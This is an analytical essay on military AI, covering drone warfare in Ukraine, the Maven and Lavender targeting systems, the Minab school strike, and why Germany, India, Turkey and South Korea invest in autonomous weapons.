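Ukraine's partners learn from the war partly through their companies. Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, has sent Ukraine more than 500 of its Vector reconnaissance drones and plans to train its target recognition software on Ukrainian data. The American company Skydio first brought a drone that was easy to jam because its radio frequencies were fixed. After more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, it released a model that changes frequency and navigates without satellites. Companies like these apply what they learn in Ukraine to the drones that European armies now order. Another American company, Shield AI, tested its V-BAT aircraft against seven jammers at once on a Ukrainian range, then used it near the front to find a Russian air defence battery for a rocket strike.

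Ukraine gets better equipment, and the companies get test conditions that no peacetime range offers. They can also advertise that their products have been used in combat, though they seldom mention failures in Ukraine, such as Skydio's first one.

Kempkey and colleagues describe the exchange among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as "already operational". Transfers of hardware support this. Iran supplied the Shahed, China supplies the Geran-4's jet engines and the V2U's circuit board, and North Korean soldiers faced Ukrainian drones while fighting in Russia's Kursk region. There is much less public evidence that the four countries share AI models or combat data. Russia adapts open Western and Chinese language models, which are available to anyone, and China's small share of the AI components does not suggest a common programme. However, China bans the sale of key drone parts to Ukraine.

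Lessons can also pass between enemies and to criminals. The American LUCAS drone programme tries to repeat Russia's success with the Geran, itself an Iranian design. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before those reports appeared, so the cartels did not need Ukraine to start them. So far, such cases have involved the spread of human skill with drones, which terminal guidance would make less necessary.

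### Cheap mass and industrial power

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), argues that the case for mass, meaning large numbers of cheap weapons, also applies to war between great powers. Aircraft without pilots need no cockpit or life support, and an air force can store them for years like missiles.

ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's main example. One air force has 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 cheaper ones. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The cheaper force wins because it scores 950², or 902,500, against 9 × 300², or 810,000. Numbers are squared because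 a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

The report estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. A country could therefore buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters for the same money, and each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as lethal (4.7 squared) to compensate. RAND considers nine to one about the largest advantage that quality can give against a capable opponent. Germany's first jet fighter had an estimated advantage of that size over the American Mustang in 1945.

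The square law assumes that every aircraft can engage every enemy at once. If the cheap aircraft arrive a few at a time, or cannot find their targets, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than their square. The 300 jets then score 2,700 against 950 and win easily. Whether the cheaper force can concentrate depends on range, communications and coordinating software, and Replicator struggled with the software. RAND also expects AI to help armies hide by directing decoys and false radio traffic, and drones that strike decoys are wasted. An FPV drone that suits a trench line in Donetsk is useless across hundreds of miles of sea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* argues that Ukraine proves countries can scale up cheap precise weapons within two years, but concedes that a war in the Pacific would need some different ones.

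If large numbers of cheap weapons decide wars, AI should favour the country with the most factories, though this inference goes beyond ScienceBlog's account of RAND's argument. By this reasoning, China gains most. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, notes that the Chinese company DJI holds 76 per cent of the world market for small commercial drones, while American and European producers cannot make advanced drones in the thousands that a long war would require.

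Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* argues that a small state can use drones to exhaust a rich one's defences. A Shahed costs about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, so each interceptor fired costs more than a hundred drones. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay on American policy, disagrees, calling the idea that drones favour smaller countries "flatly wrong".

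The two views describe different stages of a war. Cheap drones let a weaker state do serious damage quickly, before its opponent has cheap defences. If the war lasts, both sides build cheap drones and interceptors, and how many each side can produce matters more. Ukraine fits both descriptions. It built 96 per cent of the drones its forces used in 2024 and held off a much larger army, but it relied on imported electronics and allied money, and Russia has since expanded its own production. A small country without such backers could probably start this kind of war but would struggle to keep supplying it.

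## Israel and the United States: choosing targets faster in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, a pilot usually finds the target and software flies the drone over the last stretch. Israel and the United States use software earlier, to search intelligence and propose targets. These are decision-support systems, so an officer still approves each target. The officer's control depends on how long he looks at a proposal and what information he can check it against.

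### From sensor data to a strike order

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the current system works.

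Maven first brings the data together. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Analysts used to collect such material from separate terminals, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said collecting it took 97 per cent of their time and left 3 per cent for analysis.

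Computer-vision models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. Detection alone produces many false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose satellites photograph 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A model that flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles produces 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones.

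Checking the alerts against a second source can remove most of the mistakes. If radio intercepts show military traffic near 80 per cent of the launchers but only 2 per cent of the other vehicles, and the system keeps only the alerts with such traffic nearby, about 72 launchers and 20 mistakes remain. This works only if the sources are independent. If an old database entry marks a compound as military, and an analyst interprets a new photograph in the light of that entry, the photograph is not independent confirmation.

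The software also ranks targets by importance and suggests how to strike them. It lists the aircraft and batteries within reach and compares how soon each could hit, how far away it is and how much fuel it would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Since late 2024 Maven has included Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, which can answer officers' questions in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. The Pentagon has been trying to replace Claude since it fell out with Anthropic over limits on the model's use.

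People still have to approve each strike. Officers nominate a target, military lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Planners choose deliberate targets, such as headquarters buildings, in advance, while dynamic targets, such as moving launchers, appear during the fighting and may be gone within minutes.

### Maven's growth, cost and accuracy

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By January 2026 it had about 50,000, and by September more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every American combatant command uses it. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make it a programme of record by the end of September, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

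The published figures for Maven measure different things. The Pentagon's 2024 Maven contract with Palantir allowed orders of up to $480 million over five years. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon raised that ceiling to $1.275 billion in May 2025 because officials expected far more demand. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles, so Maven's own share is unknown. Tom's Hardware lists Palantir's $10 billion Army agreement beside the Maven contract, but that agreement replaced 75 existing contracts and should not count as Maven spending.

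The best public evidence of what this money buys comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000. However, exercises are a better test of speed than of whether the targets are real.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS believes Maven has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy figure. Recognising objects is also only part of the problem, since a model can label a building correctly without identifying who is inside.

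### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used targeting software on a large scale before the United States did. Its army runs a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) that proposes buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked.

The more disputed system, Lavender, concerns people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. It learned from data on known fighters which traits to look for. A 2021 book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit gave frequent changes of phone or address as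 examples of such traits.

According to these officers, Lavender at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters. The number depended on where the army set the threshold. When it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. Other errors came from shared names or from phones that had changed hands. The army approved general use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior fighter.

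The army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently.

Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. *The Guardian* published a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI in the signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find Hamas squad commanders and anti-tank crews during the fighting of 2021. This seems to contradict the first part of the denial, although the lecturer stressed that people made the decisions. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the army acknowledged that it had changed its rules.

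The 20-second and 10 per cent figures still come only from the officers' accounts. The six described their own practice, which may have differed from practice in other units or months. The error rate was also measured against the judgements of the army's own analysts, who may themselves have been wrong about some people. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly marked.

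### The arithmetic of review

The table shows what it takes to review 1,000 proposed targets at a 10 per cent error rate, which means 100 of them are wrong. The share of errors that each kind of review catches is invented, because no army publishes such figures.

| Review per target | One officer's time | Eight-hour shifts | Errors caught (assumed) | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Less than 1 | 10% | 90 |
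| 5 minutes | 83 hours | About 10 | 40% | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | About 62 | 80% | 20 |

A half-hour review therefore takes ninety times as much labour as a 20-second one, and it removes most of the speed that the software provides. Suppose staff need three and a half hours to find a target and prepare the strike, and another half hour to review it, or 240 minutes in all. Suppose software then cuts the finding and preparation to one minute. With the half-hour review, each target takes 31 minutes, which is nearly eight times as fast as before. With a 20-second review, each target takes 80 seconds, which is 180 times as fast. Even if the software prepared targets instantly, the process could not be more than eight times as fast with the half-hour review in place.

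Claims of large gains in speed raise the question of how much checking people still do. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and that language models multiply that speed by five. A fifty-fold gain is possible in gathering data and choosing weapons, but the whole process cannot speed up that much unless people also check much faster.

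An army can add reviewers. At half an hour per target, 63 officers could review the 1,000 targets in one shift, but they would need to be imagery analysts or lawyers with access to fresh intelligence, and each one added would reduce the saving in staff. The 20-person cell from the Army's exercises could review 320 targets a day if it did nothing else.

How much a review's delay matters also depends on the target. A launcher that drives off after ten minutes will be gone before a half-hour review ends, so speed and care conflict for dynamic targets. Because a building doesn't move, staff can review it as a deliberate target weeks before a war and lose almost none of the advantage of surprise.

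### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck over 38 days. The total included over 2,000 command targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Israel had made 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by mid-March.

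Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools cut work that took hours or even days to seconds, and that people always made the final decision to shoot. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Two people familiar with Maven's use said it reduced Iran's ability to strike back.

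Software probably chose fewer targets than these accounts suggest. The United States had been compiling target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and the two allies spent thousands of hours on them before the attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. For fixed sites, Maven may mainly have arranged a list that people had already drawn up.

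The pace also fell. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day, but averaged about 290 a day over the remaining 26 days. The software had not become slower, so something else limited the rate, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets.

Harper reports two lessons that Pentagon officials drew at a Washington conference in September. James Mazol, a senior research official, said the military lacked secure computing power because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a plan that matches the $46 billion for infrastructure in the 2027 request. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the military was very good at tactical uses but had not connected its supply data well enough to sustain a war of 90 or 180 days. Neither official mentioned checking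 targets, in Harper's account.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, has established the names and ages of 157 of the dead and gives them in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. They include 123 children, none older than 13.

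The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite pictures show that a wall had separated it from the base by 2016, and that it had an outdoor play area by 2017. But it was still on an American target list. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of possible targets and assigns an office to update each entry, but nobody had corrected the one for this building.

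Press reports have since identified several points at which somebody could have caught the error. Years before the war, an analyst noticed changes at the site, but colleagues missed the note and the military's systems did not exchange the information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The target-development software also carried alerts that intelligence was out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior officials bypassed those warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Staff normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike, but reviewers who saw only a current picture, without an older one for comparison, would have had little reason to doubt the label.

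People disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who built the list. He adds that software could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images, or by searching the internet, where business listings included the school. Lawfare points out that the United States mistakenly struck a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and a family there in 2021, well before Claude entered the targeting system.

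By October the account had changed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites a Bloomberg investigation which reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. This deserves more weight than the March reports because the inquiry had by then been nearly complete for months. But it comes from leaks, and the mention of over-reliance leaves unclear which checks people skipped because the software seemed to have done them. In October the Pentagon had still not released the report, and drafts of the defence policy bill in both chambers would force it to.

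The two explanations are compatible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies failures already in the targeting process. An out-of-date database entry does no harm until someone acts on it, and in a slow process somebody may notice the error first. If 1 per cent of the entries behind 13,000 strikes were out of date, 130 strikes would hit the wrong target, and a faster campaign would carry them out sooner.

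Staff shortages do not explain the failure well. About 22 officers on eight-hour shifts could have spent half an hour reviewing each of the campaign's roughly 340 targets a day, in a force with 100,000 Maven users. Some targets would have needed much longer, and Central Command's analysts may have been overwhelmed in the first days, as one person familiar with the process told *The Washington Post*. But the school was a fixed target, so it could have been checked before the war without slowing the opening attack.

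### Whether faster targeting wins wars

The argument for speed is strongest for targets that can move or shoot back. An air force that destroys radars and launchers in the first hours loses fewer aircraft afterwards, and hitting launchers before they fire protects people on its own side. The usual precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, in which six weeks of bombing weakened the Iraqi army so much that the ground war lasted only a hundred hours. Stanley called the results of Maven in Iran "magic on the battlefield".

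It is less clear that AI let armies attack at a rate they could not reach before. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible earlier. But the US Air Force's own statistics for the 2003 invasion of Iraq list nearly 20,000 aim points struck in about a month. One target can contain several aim points, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 13,000 targets in Iran, but it suggests that a large air force with enough staff could already strike at a similar rate. That is consistent with the Army's exercises, in which Maven let a much smaller staff produce the same output.

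The opening strikes also did not stop Iran from retaliating. An Army report describes Iran's attack on American bases in the first hours as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. American and allied forces intercepted most of it, but one undetected drone killed six soldiers in Kuwait. Supporters of fast targeting can answer that the first hours are too early to judge, and that Iran would have launched more in the following weeks without the strikes. Testing that would require comparing how quickly Iranian launches declined with the decline during an equally large campaign run without the software, and no such campaign exists.

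The political result is easier to see, since neither war ended quickly. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* describes American aircraft still bombing southern Iran in September, during a nominal ceasefire. Israel had software that could propose a hundred targets a day, yet the war in Gaza lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 47,000 fighters by name and counted some 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead after 19 months of war. The army disputed the figures, which also leave out fighters the army could not identify. In January 2025 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost.

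The political scientist Robert Pape reached a similar conclusion about older wars in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He argued that air power forces governments to give way mainly when it makes their military plans unworkable, and seldom through the amount of damage alone. On that view, faster targeting helps when the targets are things the enemy's plan depends on, and choosing them requires judgement about the enemy that a higher rate of strikes does not supply. Faster strikes also use up munitions sooner, which is why Stanley had turned his attention to supply chains.

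Israel and the United States both fought opponents that had no comparable targeting software. The advantage would be smaller against China, since PLA units have asked for their own decision-support systems. Feinberg justified making Maven permanent by citing the need to keep America's "data-driven decision advantage", so rivalry may explain part of the spending. Rivalry does not explain why officers bypassed the warnings about old intelligence on Iran, because no Iranian system was forcing them to hurry.

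## Germany, India, Turkey and South Korea: why smaller powers invest

China and the United States can afford to try most kinds of military AI at once, but other states have to choose among them. Germany invests because it doubts the reliability of an ally, India because it faces hostile neighbours, Turkey to support its arms industry and South Korea because it is running out of conscripts. None of the four publishes a total for military AI spending, so the available figures cover either one part of it or a larger budget that includes it.

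### Germany: strike drones and a doubtful ally

For years German lawmakers hesitated to let the army use armed drones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed their minds, and events in Washington gave Germany a second reason to rearm. On the night he won the February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz, now chancellor, said that Europe must gradually become independent of the United States. Weeks later parliament exempted most defence spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing. Germany's defence budget for 2026 came to about €108 billion, including money from a special fund.

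A small part of this goes to loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved contracts of €268 million each for two start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence (Defense News, *Once-reluctant Germany goes big on one-way attack drones*, 2026). In April the arms maker Rheinmetall received a first order of about €300 million (Taylor, *Loitering munition systems to be supplied to German military by Rheinmetall*, 2026). Onboard software searches the sensor data and proposes targets to a remote human operator. Once the operator approves one, the drone locks on and attacks.

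The defence ministry had planned a framework of more than €4 billion. The committee cut this to €2 billion because members doubted the quality of the drones, according to a summary of German press reports in Mail.ru's *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. That summary gives a ceiling of €1 billion per company, while Defense News describes €1 billion of options on top of each first contract. Both amounts are maximums. By November 2026 the firm orders covered only the munitions needed for qualification tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

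The committee had grounds for its doubts about Helsing's HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. In an internal presentation of November 2025, German defence officials wrote that only a quarter of the HX-2s in a Ukrainian front-line trial had launched successfully. The drone also lacked some planned AI functions, and jamming repeatedly cut the link to its operators. Інше ТВ's *ЗСУ відмовляються від німецьких дронів Helsing через критичний недолік* (2026) relays these findings from Bloomberg. Leaked Ukrainian documents put the HX-2's hit rate at 36 per cent, according to Origo's *300 millió eurós üzlet* (2026). Helsing called the leaked figures misleading or out of date.

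If both figures are for the same drones, the 36 per cent must be the hit rate among those that took off, because only a quarter did. Counting every drone, the rate would be 9 per cent, or about eleven drones per hit. But a drone stuck on its catapult is not lost, and crews can often try again. At the price of about €17,500 given in News.ru's *Стало известно о секретном заводе в Германии, производящем дроны для ВСУ*, a hit would then cost closer to €49,000 than to the €194,000 it would cost if all eleven drones were lost.

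A hit rate of 36 per cent is above the 25 per cent minimum that the German army apparently expects in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). At that minimum rate, the army would need to send about eight drones for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit. The launcher seems to have been the bigger problem, and Helsing may have fixed it. Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026) reported that Ukrainian demand for the drone was growing by October 2026. In November the drone passed German trials with live warheads, though without enemy jamming.

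The contracts show how a legislature can slow a purchase without stopping it. The army may not buy the drones in quantity until they pass qualification, the ministry must report to parliament regularly, and the government can cancel if a manufacturer fails. But the ministry wants the drones in 2027 for a new armoured brigade in Lithuania, so it trains soldiers on them while the tests are still running.

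The drones come from German companies but may still contain foreign technology. Rheinmetall says it produces the FV-014 within the European Union, but its statement covers only assembly and does not identify who makes the chips. Lawmakers also worried about foreign investment. The American investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, owns less than 10 per cent of Stark, and the ministry asked for written assurance that he has no say in its operations.

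### Maven in Europe

Europe depends more heavily on American software for command and targeting. NATO's military headquarters bought Palantir's Maven in 2025 and declared it ready for use across the alliance in June 2026, according to Infobae's *Alemania excluyó a Palantir, empresa estadounidense de software, de la lista* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Britain signed a three-year agreement with Palantir. France is instead developing its own platform, Arcadia, with several suppliers and wants a battlefield version by mid-2027. In July 2026 President Macron and Chancellor Merz agreed to build a European "sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from Arcadia, according to Stanciuc's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (2026).

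Germany has left Palantir off its national shortlist. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the army's cyber force, said this was because Palantir's own employees operate the software at NATO, and he found it unthinkable to give a company's staff access to Germany's national data (dpa-AFX, *Palantir-Aktie in Rot*, 2026). Palantir answers that its system can run without an internet connection and that the NATO version has no off switch. It also warns that Germany will find it harder to work with allies who use Maven.

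Germany will accept weaker software in return for control of its data. A person familiar with the selection told Reuters that none of the alternatives matches Palantir, but that they could meet about 80 per cent of the need within a year. Daum says his forces also use what NATO learns from Maven, so Germany keeps some of the benefit of the stronger software.

### India and Pakistan: before and after May 2025

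India had a small military AI programme before it fought Pakistan in 2025. Its Defence AI Project Agency, founded in 2019, had a budget of about 1 billion rupees a year, or roughly $12 million. The Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, estimated India's total spending on military AI at about $50 million a year. CSET estimated that China spent at least $1.6 billion, about thirty times as much. Both are outside estimates.

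On 7 May 2025 India bombed sites in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and the two sides fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. Both sent large numbers of drones across the border. Indian officers said Pakistan launched 300 to 400 in a single night, and that the first wreckage they examined came from Turkish Songar drones. India used Israeli-designed loitering munitions.

India has published no new total for military AI, and the partial figures include other equipment. In June 2025 the defence ministry signed emergency contracts worth nearly 20 billion rupees (about $230 million) for counter-drone systems and loitering munitions, but also for helmets and bulletproof jackets. An Indian drone industry association, whose members would receive the money, told Reuters that the country might spend up to $470 million on drones over the next one to two years, about three times the earlier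 rate. Many of those drones would be remotely piloted. The total defence budget rose by 15 per cent for 2026–27.

The most prominent system in the fighting was Akashteer, an air-defence network that the state company Bharat Electronics builds under a 2023 contract worth about $240 million. Army units used to report aircraft to one another largely by voice. Akashteer combines data from their radars into one picture, so a gun crew can see a drone its own radar has missed and two batteries do not fire at the same one. It is a decision-support system, and sorting radar tracks needs much less machine learning than recognising a camouflaged tank.

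The Indian government said that the network stopped every incoming projectile on the night of 9 May. Indian military briefers had acknowledged limited damage at four air bases, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Slow drones are also easier to stop than missiles, and Pakistan may have sent some of them only to locate Indian radars.

India tries to keep Chinese parts out of its weapons. In 2023 it barred makers of military drones from using them, and in early 2025 it cancelled orders for 400 transport drones over Chinese components. It still relies on Israeli loitering munitions, Russian S-400 air-defence missiles and, for training AI models, mostly American chips.

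Pakistan raised its defence budget by 20 per cent a month after the fighting, to 2.55 trillion rupees (about $9 billion), while cutting overall government spending. In August 2025 it announced a new rocket force. Its air force, which had set up an AI centre in 2020, was working with the Turkish company Baykar to assemble drones in Pakistan. Pakistan gives no figure for its spending on AI, and because it buys much of its equipment from China and Turkey, other countries cover some of the development costs.

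Of the four cases, India's rivalry with Pakistan comes closest to an arms race, since both countries increased purchases of the same weapons within months of each other. But the increases followed a war, so each side may be replacing stocks and correcting faults as well as matching its rival. India also plans against China, whose troops fought Indian troops in a deadly border clash in 2020. Indian purchases meant for the Chinese border still worry Pakistan, which can then turn to China for help. The three countries can therefore arm in sequence even if neither India nor Pakistan wants a race.

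### Turkey: drones as an export industry

Turkey learned from experience to distrust its foreign suppliers. The United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. In 2020 Canada suspended exports of the cameras used on Turkey's best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, after they turned up in Azerbaijan's war against Armenia. The Turkish company Aselsan then supplied a replacement, and was competing with the Canadian manufacturer by the time Canada resumed case-by-case approvals in 2024.

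Foreign sales pay for much of Turkey's defence industry. Turkish officials put defence exports at about $10 billion in 2025, and Baykar, the maker of the TB2, reported about $2.2 billion in exports of its own. These revenues include sales of ordinary drones, ships and ammunition as well as AI. Exports give Turkey a reason to invest even without an immediate threat, because a company that sells most of its output abroad must keep offering something its competitors lack, which at present means more autonomy.

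Baykar's Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet, is supposed to free Turkey from relying on American aircraft. It first flew in December 2022, and Baykar says that in November 2025 it shot down a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile. Hitting a target drone on a planned flight is a technical achievement, but it is little evidence of how the jet would perform against a pilot who manoeuvres and jams. Turkey also intends to fly the Kizilelma from the *Anadolu*, a ship with a short flight deck that it had meant to fill with F-35s. Early versions use Ukrainian engines, so Turkey still depends on a foreign supplier, and that supplier's factories are within range of Russian missiles.

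The Kargu-2 is much smaller, a quadcopter of about seven kilograms from the state-controlled company STM. It became famous because of one paragraph in a March 2021 report by the United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that in 2020 forces of the Tripoli government had "hunted down" retreating fighters and supply convoys, using armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. Newspapers reported this as the first time a machine had killed people without a human decision.

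The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or describe an attack in which the software had selected the target. It did not explain how it knew what mode the drones were flying in, which can seldom be determined from wreckage. Terminal guidance also works without a data link, so the lack of one does not show that the software chose the target.

STM's chief executive denied the story and said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had reason to say so after the report caused an outcry, and its earlier advertising had promoted the Kargu's autonomous mode. Kargu-2 drones were probably in Libya and had some ability to attack without a link to an operator, but apparently nobody has shown publicly whether they chose their own targets there. There is better evidence that Russia's V2U drone has chosen its own targets.

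### South Korea: fewer soldiers, more machines

South Korea's armed forces shrank from about 563,000 troops in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025, according to its defence ministry. The number of men turning 20 fell by about 30 per cent over the same period. North Korea has well over a million soldiers. The South Korean ministry says it aims to shift from "manpower-heavy forces to a technology-centered military", according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026).

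South Korea's defence ministry asked for 73.3 trillion won for 2027, and the National Assembly granted 72.6 trillion, an increase of 7.3 per cent (The Korea Herald, *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%*, 2026). Legislators cut the request mainly because a stronger won had made foreign weapons cheaper. The stronger won also makes the smaller budget worth more in dollars ($54.7 billion) than the request was when the ministry announced it (about $53.5 billion). Only part of the money is for AI. Arthur's *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (2026) reported that the drone budget was to rise by almost 20 per cent and that spending on AI and uncrewed ground surveillance was also to increase.

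South Korea's defence ministry plans to have 110,000 drones and 500,000 trained operators by 2029. Defence minister Ahn Gyu-back wants soldiers to treat the drone as a "second personal weapon", according to a Reuters report cited in РБК-Україна's *Південна Корея готує пів мільйона операторів дронів*. The plan makes each soldier more dangerous but does not by itself replace any. It provides more than four operators per drone and more operators than the country now has troops, so the total must include conscripts who will have finished their service by then. To reduce the number of soldiers needed, software would have to let one operator fly several drones.

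Automating border surveillance can save soldiers more directly. A post with two sentries around the clock needs six soldiers a day in eight-hour shifts, so ten posts need sixty. If cameras and software let two people watch all ten, six would be enough. South Korea has pursued this kind of automation since at least 2006, when Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a sentry gun with cameras that could detect an intruder. Reports disagree on whether the gun could fire without a person's order. The company said it could not.

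The saving in soldiers depends on how those who remain respond to alarms, and each of them has more alarms to judge. On New Year's Day 2022 a man climbed the border fence and crossed from South Korea into North Korea. Cameras filmed him and a sensor raised the alarm, but the guards missed him on the footage, and the patrol sent to the fence found nothing unusual and left.

South Korea's army is also studying AI for routine work. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor* describes a project that covers predicting when vehicles will need repair and using robots for maintenance and in warehouses. This work is unrelated to what North Korea buys. Other parts of the programme do respond to Pyongyang, which says it has used AI in a new torpedo and a hypersonic missile. The United States is another reason for Seoul to invest.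 President Trump scaled back joint exercises in August 2026, and Seoul wants to take over wartime command of the allied forces on the peninsula.

Ahn says the new drones will contain no Chinese parts, which will be hard to achieve in such numbers. Ukraine, which has far more experience making drones, reportedly needed an exemption from European Union rules to keep buying Chinese components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026).

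South Korea has also shown how easily a leader can misuse drones, because he can send them where he would hesitate to send a pilot. A court sentenced the former president Yoon Suk Yeol to 30 years in prison, partly for sending military drones into North Korea in 2024 to create a pretext for martial law. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, dissolved the drone command involved. Its replacement handles policy and development, while individual units keep control of operations. Yoon's decision was at fault rather than an autonomous weapon, so a rule about human control over targeting would not have stopped him.

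### Whether defence money can loosen the American and Chinese lead

Bego's Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (2026) argues that such investment could make AI less of a two-country contest. Governments that fear depending on other countries pay domestic companies to build military systems. The companies gain customers, engineers and investors, and some of what they learn spreads to civilian products, as happened when Cold War contracts helped to create Silicon Valley. If investors also lose patience with the cost of the largest models, they may move money to cheaper ones that smaller countries can use.

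Bego thinks smaller states have a better chance in the races to spread AI through the economy and find uses for it than in the race to build the most advanced AI. She acknowledges that the United States still invests about three times as much in defence technology as all European NATO members together, and calls her conclusions "inevitably speculative". She does not consider how well the weapons work, though a drone industry will not attract customers for long if its drones fail to launch.

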